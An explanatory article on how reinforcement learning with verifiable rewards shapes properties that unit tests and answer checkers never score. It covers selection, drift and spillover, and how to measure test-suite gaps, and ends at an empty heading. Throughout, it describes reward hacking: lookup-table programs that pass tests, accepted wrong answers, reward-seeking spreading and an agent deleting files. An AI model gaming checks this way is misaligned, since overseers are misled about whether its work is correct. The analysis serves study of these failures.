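# Incomplete verifier coverage: what happens in training to properties the checker never scores

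## What does a verifier check, and what does it leave out?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers can be checked by a computer program, called the verifier. The model attempts each problem many times, the verifier marks each attempt as right or wrong, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the model's final answer with a stored one, and in programming it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, and the method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to build its reasoning model R1. RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

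Verifiers are attractive because their reward is easy to compute and needs no human judge. Earlier methods relied on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people prefer. A model in training can learn to score well on a reward model without giving better answers. Answer keys and unit tests are harder to exploit in this way, but they check fewer of the things people care about. For example, people want a program to work on untested inputs and to be readable by the next programmer, and unit tests check neither. A coverage gap is any difference between outputs that matters to people but that the verifier does not detect.

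### From a prompt to an update

Each round of training begins with a prompt, such as a contest problem. The policy, which is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, produces a group of attempts, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek-AI reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its first version of R1 made 16 attempts per question, with 32 questions in each training step.

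An algorithm has to turn these rewards into changes to the model. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. The "advantage" of attempt *i* in a group of *G* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

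Suppose 5 of 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.48 and each failing one has −0.67. The update raises the probability of each passing output and lowers that of each failing one, in proportion to its advantage. A cap limits how much one step can change the policy, and a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, discourages the policy from moving far from a reference copy of the model. The updated policy then makes the next attempts.

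All passing attempts in a group get the same advantage, however much they differ. If every attempt passes, each reward equals the group average, so all the advantages are zero and the group affects the update only through the KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong outputs.

DeepSeek's reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for format, chiefly for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The developers deliberately left the reasoning itself unscored because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. With this reward, the model improved greatly on the measure they chose. Its single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

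### Self-training: keeping what passes

Supervised fine-tuning, the older approach, trains a model to imitate example outputs. It raises the probability of every token in the example, including variable names and comments as well as the answer. Self-training replaces the human examples with outputs that the model, or another model, generated, and usually keeps only those that a verifier accepts. In *STaR* (2022), the model writes out reasoning for each problem, is fine-tuned on the reasoning that ends in the right answer, and then repeats the cycle. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to competition mathematics and introductory programming, using Google's PaLM 2 models.

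Fine-tuning on accepted outputs closely resembles RLVR. Singh and colleagues maximise the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where *x* is the prompt, *y* the output, *r* the reward and *p* the probability that the model assigns to the output. With rewards of 0 and 1, a rejected output contributes nothing to the average and an accepted one becomes an ordinary fine-tuning example. The main difference they find is that standard reinforcement learning samples outputs from the constantly updated policy, while their method samples from a frozen copy from the previous round. *DeepSeekMath* adds that GRPO pushes the model away from incorrect outputs, while fine-tuning on accepted outputs ignores them and reinforces all the correct ones equally.

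Both methods use the verdict to select text and then reinforce all of it, including parts that did not affect the verdict. *STaR* explicitly assumes that reasoning that reaches the right answer is better than reasoning that does not. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can fail. One variant of *STaR* shows the model the correct answer in advance on hard problems. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, they got substantially more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

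### The part of the output that decides the reward

Let *s(y)* stand for the part of output *y* that the verifier inspects. The reward then has the form

R(x, y) = g(x, s(y))

and two outputs with the same *s(y)* get the same reward, whatever else separates them. An unscored property is a feature that can vary while the reward stays the same.

For mathematics, *s(y)* is the final answer. In the usual setup, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model writes its reasoning between two markers and puts its answer in a box. The program then compares the contents of the box with the stored answer. However long the reasoning is, the program checks only this final answer, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the "verifiable dot" in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. According to *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), the training objective reinforces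 any reasoning that yields a correct answer.

For code, *s(y)* is behaviour on the tested inputs. If the tests pair inputs I_1, …, I_m with expected outputs O_1, …, O_m, then

s(y) = (Exec(y, I_1), …, Exec(y, I_m))

where Exec(y, I) is what program *y* returns when it runs on input *I*. The reward is 1 if every result matches and 0 otherwise. The program's text enters only through what it does when it runs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, who use this reward, stress that passing is a necessary condition for correctness and not a sufficient one. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula for an "assumed ideal test suite", and the word "assumed" carries a good deal of weight there.

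Stricter verifiers also leave some things unchecked. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi note that it does not certify that the formal statement captures the problem someone meant to pose.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat incomplete coverage as an axiom. They describe an output's quality by *N* numbers, one per dimension, and any evaluation, including human ratings, as a projection onto a smaller number *K* of dimensions. The axiom is hard to dispute for complex tasks. But nobody can list all the dimensions of a good program, so their measure of incompleteness, (N − K)/N, is more useful for reasoning than for measurement.

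### Five programs that pass

For example, a prompt asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value in sorted order or, if the list has even length, the average of the two middle values. The verifier runs the function on [5], [3, 1, 2] and [9, 4, 7, 1, 8] and expects 5, 2 and 7. All three lists have odd length, so the tests don't cover even-length lists. Five of 16 attempts pass.

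| Program | How it works | What the tests do not register |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | Sorts a copy of the list and treats odd and even lengths separately | No fault to register |
| Odd-only program | Sorts a copy and always returns a single element | Returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], where the median is 2.5 |
| Lookup table | Stores the three expected answers | Has no answer for any other list |
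| Reordering program | Sorts the caller's own list, then returns the right median | Leaves the caller's list in a different order |
| 80-line program | Returns the right median by a tangled route | Nobody can readily follow or change it |

For all five, *s(y)* is (5, 2, 7), so all five get reward 1. With eleven failures in the group, each has an advantage of +1.48, and training pushes as hard toward the lookup table as toward the correct program. If the group contained only these five, the verifier's rewards would not push training toward any of them.

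### Two kinds of coverage gap

The odd-only program and the lookup table are false positives, which are wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The tests check correctness incompletely, and better tests of the same type would narrow this gap. The list [1, 2, 3, 4] is enough to reject the odd-only program, and almost any new list exposes the lookup table. Engineers can estimate the gap, for instance with a mutation score, which is the share of small errors deliberately introduced into a correct program that a test suite detects.

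On real problem sets, the gap between passing the tests and being correct can be wide. Xu and colleagues took two small open models, before any reinforcement learning, and measured what share of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. It was about a fifth on CodeContests, about a quarter on LiveCodeBench and about two thirds on TACO. The tests caught between 82% and 91% of all wrong programs, but correct programs were rare. For the smaller model on TACO, the figures imply roughly 6 correct programs in every 100 attempts. The tests reject about 83 of the 94 wrong ones, so about 11 wrong programs pass, more than the number of correct ones. Public tests are a weak check, and a fuller suite should do better, but on problems the model rarely solves, even a suite that misses few wrong programs can leave many among those that pass.

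The reordering program and the 80-line program return the right median for every list, so comparing more returned values would not distinguish them from the correct program. They differ from it in qualities other than correctness, and those differences can still cause harm. If the reordering program is given a week's temperatures in date order, code that later reads the first entry as Monday's will get the coldest day's instead.

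*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, takes its terms for code quality from the software standard ISO/IEC 25010: functional correctness, maintainability, performance efficiency and security. On SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects, Kadam found that leading coding agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. Across thirteen current models, maintainability and security improved with general capability, but efficiency did not. These figures compare finished models, so they show that code can pass its tests and still be poor, but not how much RLVR contributes to the problem. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a bug fix replaces a whole function with a correct but unrecognisable one. The fix passes every test but is of little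 use to the programmer who has to maintain it.

The boundary between the two kinds depends on the specification, and Gupta and Joshi write that what the designer intends the reward to capture is "already a choice". If the prompt had required the function not to modify its input, the reordering program would be wrong, and a test comparing the list before and after the call would catch it. In mathematics, a right answer that rests on two cancelling mistakes is a correct output with bad reasoning if the task is to find a number, but a false positive if the task is to give a valid argument.

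A faulty verifier is a separate problem from either kind of gap, because it gives wrong results on the property it does check. For example, a program that compares answers character by character rejects "0.5" when the stored answer is "1/2".

### What a fixed verifier holds steady

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out what training guarantees when a fixed verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The objective is *p*, the probability that the verifier accepts an output. In their idealised model, where the policy changes smoothly in the direction that raises the objective, *p* never falls. But the probability of a correct output is p(1 − q), where *q* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and the objective does not include *q*. If acceptance rises from 40% to 60% while *q* rises from 10% to 50%, the reward increases by half but the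 rate of correct outputs drops from 36% to 30%.

Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record of prompts, outputs, verdicts and gradients has the same statistical distribution whether the accepted outputs are all correct or partly wrong. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, and no automatic correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. This is a worst-case result, because the proof allows for every notion of correctness consistent with the verdicts. Someone who knows what a median is will immediately see the fault in the lookup table, but only by using knowledge that the verifier did not supply.

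Their theorems concern correctness, but the first step also applies to readability or side effects, which are likewise missing from the objective. The KL penalty does act on the whole output, but it can constrain it only loosely. In *DeepSeek-R1*, its weight was 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. A fixed verifier therefore constrains only what it measures. Other properties can drift, meaning change during training for any reason, although the lack of a constraint does not explain why they would. The share of passing programs that use the lookup table could rise from 1% to nearly 100% without changing the average reward, as long as the overall pass rate stayed the same.

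## Why would a property that is never scored change?

Four causes can make an unscored property change. The property may be correlated with passing the verifier, so that training selects for both. It may require more of a limited resource that passing also needs, such as output length. It may drift randomly, because each update uses a limited sample of attempts. Finally, training on one prompt may change the property on another, because the same parameters produce both answers.

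One equation covers all of these. Let *t(x, y)* be the score of output *y* on some trait, for example 1 if a bug fix rewrites the whole function and 0 if it does not, and let *T* be the average of *t* over the policy's outputs. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor ω(x, y). Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, the average of ω under the old policy is 1. The change in the trait is therefore

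ΔT = E[ωt] − E[t] = E[ωt] − E[ω]·E[t] = Cov(ω, t)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive this result for language models and identify it as the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not target it and it spreads or dwindles anyway. Their full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the output stays the same, such as a pattern in the network's internal activations. For a property of the text, that term is zero, because a full rewrite is still a full rewrite after the update.

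The equation holds for any update, whatever its cause, so it describes a change without explaining it. Explaining the change requires knowing what determines ω.

### Selection

The simplest assumption is that an update reweights outputs by their reward alone, so that ω is proportional to exp(ηr), where η measures how strongly the update favours high rewards. When η is small, exp(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, and the Price equation becomes

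ΔT ≈ η · Cov(t, r)

A trait becomes more common if outputs that have it tend to pass, and rarer if they tend to fail, even if the trait itself has no effect on whether they pass.

For example, a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug, all equally likely, and four of them pass the tests.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite of the function | 3 | 1 |
| Small patch | 1 | 3 |

Half of the fixes are rewrites, and half pass the tests, which don't measure how much of the function a fix replaces. The average of *t·r* is 3/8, so the covariance is 3/8 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. At η = 1, the approximation gives a rewrite share of 62.5%, and the exact share is (3e + 1)/(4e + 4), or about 62%. With stronger reweighting, the share reaches 69% at η = 2 and 73% at η = 3, and levels off towards 75%, the share of rewrites among the passing fixes.

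For a reward of 0 or 1, the covariance has a more informative form:

Cov(t, r) = p(1 − p) · (T_pass − T_fail)

*p* is the pass rate, and T_pass and T_fail are the trait's averages among passing and failing outputs. Selection needs both passes and failures, so it is strongest when half the attempts pass and weakens as the model learns to solve the problem. However, the total change can be largest on problems the model nearly always fails at first. If 5% of the fixes passed at the start, with the same averages of 75% and 25%, the share of rewrites would begin at 27.5% and could rise by 47.5 points, compared with 25 points in the original example.

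Rewrites might pass more often because they remove faults that a small patch would leave in place. Or the model might tend to rewrite functions it has understood, and pass because of that understanding, so that a small patch would have passed just as often. Training favours rewrites in both cases, but asking the model to return to small patches would lower the pass rate only in the first.

GRPO does not reweight outputs in exactly this exponential way, so Soubki and colleagues tested it in a toy setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the output. The researchers also gave some outputs a trait that was not part of the reward, and controlled how strongly it correlated with the hidden quality. Under GRPO, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A trait that no output displayed could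 not become more or less common.

### Competition for effort or length

Selection takes the correlation between a trait and the reward as given. Economists have a theory of why that correlation might be negative for things people value. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who can measure only part of an employee's work. The employee puts effort *e₁* into a task that earns pay at rate α and effort *e₂* into a task that earns nothing extra, and bears a cost C(e₁, e₂). The employee does some of the unpaid task anyway, because a certain amount of work is agreeable. Maximising α·e₁ − C(e₁, e₂) gives the effect of higher pay for the first task on effort in the second:

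de₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The subscripts mark second derivatives of the cost, and the denominator is positive for a cost function that curves upwards in every direction. The sign therefore depends on C₁₂, which measures how much harder the second task becomes when the employee does more of the first. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, C₁₂ is positive and the employee puts less effort into the unpaid task. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employee puts more effort into it. Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example is a teacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and neglects curiosity and creative thinking. They conclude that a fixed wage can be better than any reward for the measurable task when the neglected one matters enough.

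In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) apply similar reasoning to an AI system's objective. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, the objective includes only *J* of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all *L*. A system that optimises the objective will give up any amount of an omitted attribute for a little more of an included one. They derive the conditions under which the person's overall welfare eventually falls without limit, even if it rose at first.

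A language model does not get tired, so the theory must rely on another scarce resource, and the most obvious candidate is length. Training runs usually limit the number of tokens in an attempt, and an attempt that reaches the limit before giving its answer fails. Tokens used for comments are unavailable for working through awkward cases. Attempts with long comments therefore fail more often, so the covariance between comments and reward becomes negative and selection makes comments rarer. Competition thus works through selection, but it offers a way to predict the sign of the covariance in advance.

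The theory predicts that a property will decline when it uses a scarce resource that passing also needs. For example, if attempts at easy problems use only a third of the allowed length, they have room for comments, so the model might keep comments on easy problems and drop them on hard ones, where there is little length to spare. The theory predicts that a property will improve when it helps the model pass. Splitting a long program into well-named parts may help the model keep track of what it has written, and a comment that states what the next lines should do may make those lines more likely to be right. In that case, training improves readability even though the checker never scores it.

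Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's most pessimistic result does not carry over directly to unit tests. In their setup, sacrificing more of the unscored properties always raises the objective, whereas a pass/fail reward has a maximum. Once every attempt passes, making the code less readable earns no more reward. A bonus for speed or brevity on top of the tests would restore the pressure on readability, because a program can nearly always be made a little faster or shorter.

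### Undirected drift

A trait with no true correlation to the reward can still change, because training works from samples. Suppose that half of a model's attempts pass, half contain comments, and the two are independent. In any one group of 16 attempts, the commented ones will do somewhat better or worse than the others by luck. The covariance in such a group typically differs from zero by about 0.5 × 0.5/√16, or 0.06, which is half the true covariance in the bug-fix example. The update then shifts the trait just as it would if the correlation were real. In a training step the size of DeepSeek's for R1, with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, the typical error falls to about 0.011.

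These errors have no preferred direction, but nothing reverses them, so they add up like a random walk. Over *k* steps, a true covariance moves the trait in proportion to *k*, while the errors move it in proportion to √k. With 512 attempts per step, even a true covariance of 0.001 moves the trait further than the errors do after about 120 steps. The errors should therefore matter most in short runs, with small batches, and for traits that are really unrelated to passing.

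Self-training has a simpler version of the same process. If a model learns perfectly from *N* of its own accepted outputs, and a trait is equally common among accepted and rejected ones, the trait's share in the next round varies around its current share, *T*, with a standard deviation of √(T(1 − T)/N). With 100 examples and a share of 50%, that is five percentage points per round, and each round starts from wherever the last one ended. Biologists call this genetic drift. If it continues long enough, one variant replaces all the others, and the model has no examples from which to relearn them. Training sets usually contain thousands of outputs, which slows drift for a habit that appears in all of them, but a habit confined to a few prompts has a much smaller effective *N* and so drifts faster.

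Gradient training can also widen a small lead. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the formula for two outputs to the same prompt that both pass. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each possible output, and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do for tokens. A gradient step raises an output's number in proportion to π(y)·(r(y) − V), where π(y) is the output's current probability and *V* the pass rate. A likely output therefore gets a bigger push than an unlikely one with the same reward. For two passing outputs with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the odds between them change at the rate

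d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

If a policy writes a tidy solution 20% of the time and a tangled one 5% of the time, the gap between them widens as long as some attempts fail, even though the verifier scores both the same. Training would strengthen a model's existing habits in this way, whether they are good or bad. If two variants start out almost equally common, chance early in training can decide which one comes to dominate.

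Repeating a training run is a natural way to tell selection from drift, because selection should push the runs in the same direction and drift should make them diverge. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that separate runs from the same model on the same data led to distinct linguistic habits in the reasoning. Undirected drift would produce that result, but so would selection if the model happened to find a different way of solving the problems early in each run and training then reinforced whatever wording came with it.

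### Spillover between prompts

A network does not have separate parameters for each prompt, so an update for one changes its outputs for others. The proof in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how RLVR can make a model abandon most of its strategies, writes the change in an output's probability as a sum of reward-driven contributions, including some from other prompts, plus a separate term for the noise in the batch. Li and colleagues use a noise-free version for very small gradient steps:

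d/dt log π(y | x) = (1/N) · Σ_x′ Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ]

The sum runs over all *N* training prompts x′, and *y′* is an attempt at x′. The kernel *K* measures how much a parameter change that makes *y′* more likely on x′ also makes *y* more likely on *x*. The term for *x* is the ordinary effect of training on that prompt. The other terms are spillover from other prompts, and they would disappear if each prompt had its own parameters.

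Li and colleagues tested this with a two-layer transformer small enough for them to compute the probability of every answer exactly. It solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing among 100 possible answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer but kept the number of verifier errors constant. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one, the figure after training was 16% on average. In a control model with separate parameters for each problem, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

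The reduction came from the problems where the checker rejected a given wrong answer. Training on each of them made that answer less likely on every problem, including the one where it would have earned a reward. In a simplified version of the theory, a wrong answer spreads roughly when the share of problems where the checker accepts it exceeds the model's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so the same answer can spread early and become less common later.

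The experiment supports the relative claim better than the absolute one. Hacking, the researchers' term for accepted wrong answers, rose with sharing at every learning rate at which training converged. But the ten runs that averaged 16% ended between 2% and 56%, and their median was slightly below the starting value. At a learning rate three times as high, all ten runs ended well above the starting value.

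The same formula applies to habits of style. A habit can spread to a prompt where it is useless or harmful if it correlates with success on other prompts the network treats as similar. A model that learns to rewrite long, badly broken functions may start rewriting functions that contain a single typo.

Soubki and colleagues' main language-model experiment is a clear example, although they present it as a test of the Price equation. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of hints that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. After training, the researchers gave each model only wrong hints and measured how much these shifted its answers towards the suggested option. Models whose training hints had been right at least half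 the time followed almost every wrong hint.

Following a wrong hint always fails, so selection on questions with wrong hints would, by itself, have taught the model to ignore hints. The habit of following them must have come from questions where the hint was right. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is twice as accurate as a guess, so following it helps a model that is poor at arithmetic. The Price equation tracked the change closely, but the researchers calculated its estimates from each output's probability before and after the update. The match therefore confirms that they measured the change well, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

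On 3 December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, in place of the mostly qualitative arguments used so far. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They want to identify which pressures spread traits that conflict with developers' intentions (misaligned traits), so that developers can act on the cause.

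If every prompt on which a habit works reinforces it, the variety of training tasks should affect which habits become dominant. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, studies this with a toy mathematical model of reward-seeking, which means working out what will score well and doing that. A trick for one kind of task is reinforced only by that task, while reward-seeking can be reinforced by all of them. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at the start, and the variety required grows roughly as a power of that initial rarity. The essay's result is a hypothesis about real models. Reward-seeking is a particularly awkward unscored property because a model that solves a task to get the reward can produce the same output as one that solves it for another reason.

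### Telling the causes apart

The four causes call for different remedies, so it helps to know which of them is at work. Each suggests an experiment.

| Cause | Direction of the change | Do repeated runs agree? | What should reduce the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Follows the trait's correlation with passing | Mostly | Adding tasks on which outputs without the trait pass just as often |
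| Competition | Down if the trait uses up what passing needs, up if it helps | Mostly | Raising the length limit |
| Undirected drift | Unpredictable | No | Using more attempts per update |
| Spillover | Depends on the other prompts | Mostly, if the prompts are the same | Training separate models on different kinds of prompt |

An average over many prompts can change even when the property being measured stays the same on each prompt. Suppose the passing fixes for hard bugs are mostly rewrites and those for easy bugs are mostly patches. As the model learns to fix more of the hard bugs, rewrites will make up a larger share of all passing fixes, even if the mix stays the same for each bug. In Li and colleagues' multiplication problems, this effect alone would have raised the overall share of accepted answers that were wrong by almost six percentage points. Li and colleagues avoided it by computing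 the share for each problem first and then averaging.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

Let π₀ be the reference policy, usually the starting model. For a single prompt, the objective with a KL penalty is

Σ_y π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, take the derivative with respect to each π(y) and set it equal to a constant λ:

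r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β = λ

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

This is the reweighting from the bug-fix example, with η = 1/β. For two outputs *y* and *y′* with the same reward, the exponential factors cancel:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′)

At the optimum, the relative odds of equally rewarded outputs are exactly the same as in the reference model. Li and colleagues describe RLVR at this optimum as a filter that raises the probability of accepted outputs without changing their proportions. Shifting probability among equally rewarded outputs would increase the penalty for departing from the reference model without raising the reward, so the penalty opposes undirected drift.

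The penalty does not remove selection. With β = 1, the share of rewrites rises to 62%, and with β = 0.1 it is already almost exactly 75%. In this example, the share of rewrites and the pass rate rise together, so a stronger penalty can't limit one without limiting the other.

The protection against drift can also be weak. If 1% of a model's passing programs are lookup tables, and training drifts until all of them are, the KL divergence grows by about log(100), or 4.6. At the weight of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, this adds a penalty of 0.0046 units of reward, which is less than the reward gained by raising the pass rate half a percentage point. Each time DeepSeek replaced the reference model, the new reference included any drift up to that point. The derivation also assumes that training can adjust the outputs for each prompt separately, which shared parameters do not allow.

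### Does reinforcement learning stay close to its starting point anyway?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a reason to expect unscored properties to drift less than the lack of constraints would suggest. They trained models on new tasks by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty, and compared them at equal accuracy on the new task. The models trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs, so it strengthens solutions that were already fairly likely and, among the many policies that solve a task, tends towards the one closest to the starting model.

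This does not contradict Sullivan and Koller's theorem that RLVR allows a model's reasoning to drift without limit from human language, because *RL's Razor* describes what training tends to do, not everything the reward permits.

The tendency is good evidence against large undirected drift. It offers no protection from selection, as the bug-fix example shows. If a policy π always passes, its divergence from the starting policy splits into two parts:

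KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ π₀ given a pass) + log(1/p)

The second part depends only on the original pass rate *p*, and the first is zero if π keeps the passing outputs in their original proportions. The closest policy that always passes is therefore the starting model filtered to its passing outputs. Rewrites make up 75% of that policy's fixes, and its divergence is log 2, or 0.69. A policy that always passed but kept rewrites at the original half of fixes would have to use the one passing patch much more often. Its divergence would be 0.84, which puts it further from the starting model than the policy with more rewrites.

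A rare behavior can also become much more common with only a small divergence. Suppose 0.1% of a coding agent's solutions delete a file they should have left alone, and training raises this to 2%. This twentyfold increase requires a divergence of only about 0.04, a small fraction of what the model in the example needs to learn to pass every time.

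## How can one find out what a test suite fails to check?

A test suite's results cannot show what it fails to check, so that information has to come from another source, such as the code of a reference program, the task description, someone trying to cheat, or a second set of tests. These sources take very different amounts of effort to use, and the ones that take the least effort miss the most gaps.

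### Coverage and mutation score

The cheapest measure is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions instead, so an "if" statement has one branch for true and one for false. For the median task, an engineer could compute both on a reference program with five lines in its body:

```
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
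    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The three odd-length tests never run the last line, so line coverage is 80% and branch coverage is 50%. The coverage report marks that line as code the tests don't check.

A test can run a line of code without checking that it works correctly. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to write short test suites, gives the example of a test that asserts only that a result "is not None". Such a test can run much of a function and still pass on most wrong versions of it. The mutation score measures how well a suite detects errors. Each mutant is a copy of the reference program with one deliberate error, and the score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

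Four mutants of the median program serve as an example. Two change s[m] in the odd-length branch, one to s[m − 1] and the other to s[m + 1]. The other two change the last line, one by replacing the plus sign with a minus and the other by replacing s[m − 1] with s[m + 1].

| Tests | Lines run | Branches taken | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three odd-length lists | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
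| The same, plus [2, 2, 2, 2] | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| The same, plus [1, 2, 3, 4] instead | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The list of four twos brings coverage to 100%, but the odd-only program still passes because it returns 2 for that list. The surviving mutant reveals this gap in the tests. The list [1, 2, 3, 4] rejects the odd-only program and catches all four mutants.

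The reordering program and the 80-line program still pass when both scores are 100%. A mutant that sorted the caller's list in place would survive, which would show that no test checks the list afterwards. But mutation tools mostly make small syntax changes, such as replacing "<" with "≤", so someone would have to think of side effects before adding such a mutant. No mutant can expose unreadable code, because mutants differ from the original in what they do. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical example of a sorting function that must leave its input unchanged. It adds that a test copied from a program that sorts in place can preserve the fault.

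Both scores are also measured on the reference program, not the submission. If a model's program has a special routine for lists of more than a thousand entries, the tests may never run it, even if they cover 100% of the reference program.

Among test suites of similar size, coverage is only weakly related to catching faults, while catching mutants does correlate with catching real faults, according to older research summarised in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated two of the classic studies with about 101,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Models whose tests had higher coverage also tended to catch more mutants, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. Among suites written by the same model, however, the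 correlations of coverage with mutation score and with real bugs caught were typically below 0.2. Coverage can therefore help someone choose between test writers, but it is a poor guide to whether the tests for a particular task are good enough. One reason is that coverage is often near its ceiling. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), nearly every working suite had line coverage close to 100%, while mutation scores varied widely, and the correlation between the two was 0.11.

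An average score also doesn't show which kinds of input the tests miss. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, listed the inputs and paths that tests ought to exercise in 895 complex Java functions, and compared the lists with tests from four models. The tests included a null value in 35% of the cases where one was relevant, an empty input in 39% and a negative number in 24%, compared with more than 93% for true/false values. Error-handling code scored lowest, at 0.10 out of 1. The researchers note that people who write tests have the same bias towards normal inputs. Because the lists come from each function's code, they can reveal an untested error handler but not a missing one.

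No fixed number of tests is enough for every function. Huang and colleagues looked at how many tests each of 100 functions needed before adding more did little to raise the mutation score. The median was three, but the number ranged from one to fourteen, and neither the function's length nor its complexity predicted it.

### Adding tests in bulk

A reference program can also supply the right answers for new inputs, which makes extra tests easy to add. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a tool called EvalPlus to add tests this way to HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that was then the standard test of code generation. ChatGPT wrote varied inputs for each problem, and a program altered them thousands of times, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The average number of tests per problem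 rose from 9.6 to 764.

With more tests, the largest drop in measured pass rate among 26 models was between 19% and 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had. The original tests had missed an error in a ChatGPT program that was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorted the elements but then converted them to a set, which does not keep the order. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it. *DolphCoder* (2024) describes how the same treatment gave MBPP, a set of simple Python problems with three tests each, about 35 times as many tests.

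The new HumanEval suite still caught nearly as many errors after Liu and colleagues cut it to about 16 tests per problem, so most of the gain came from a few well-chosen inputs. They also found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, and any method that takes its expected answers from a reference solution will repeat that solution's mistakes.

### Comparison with a gold patch

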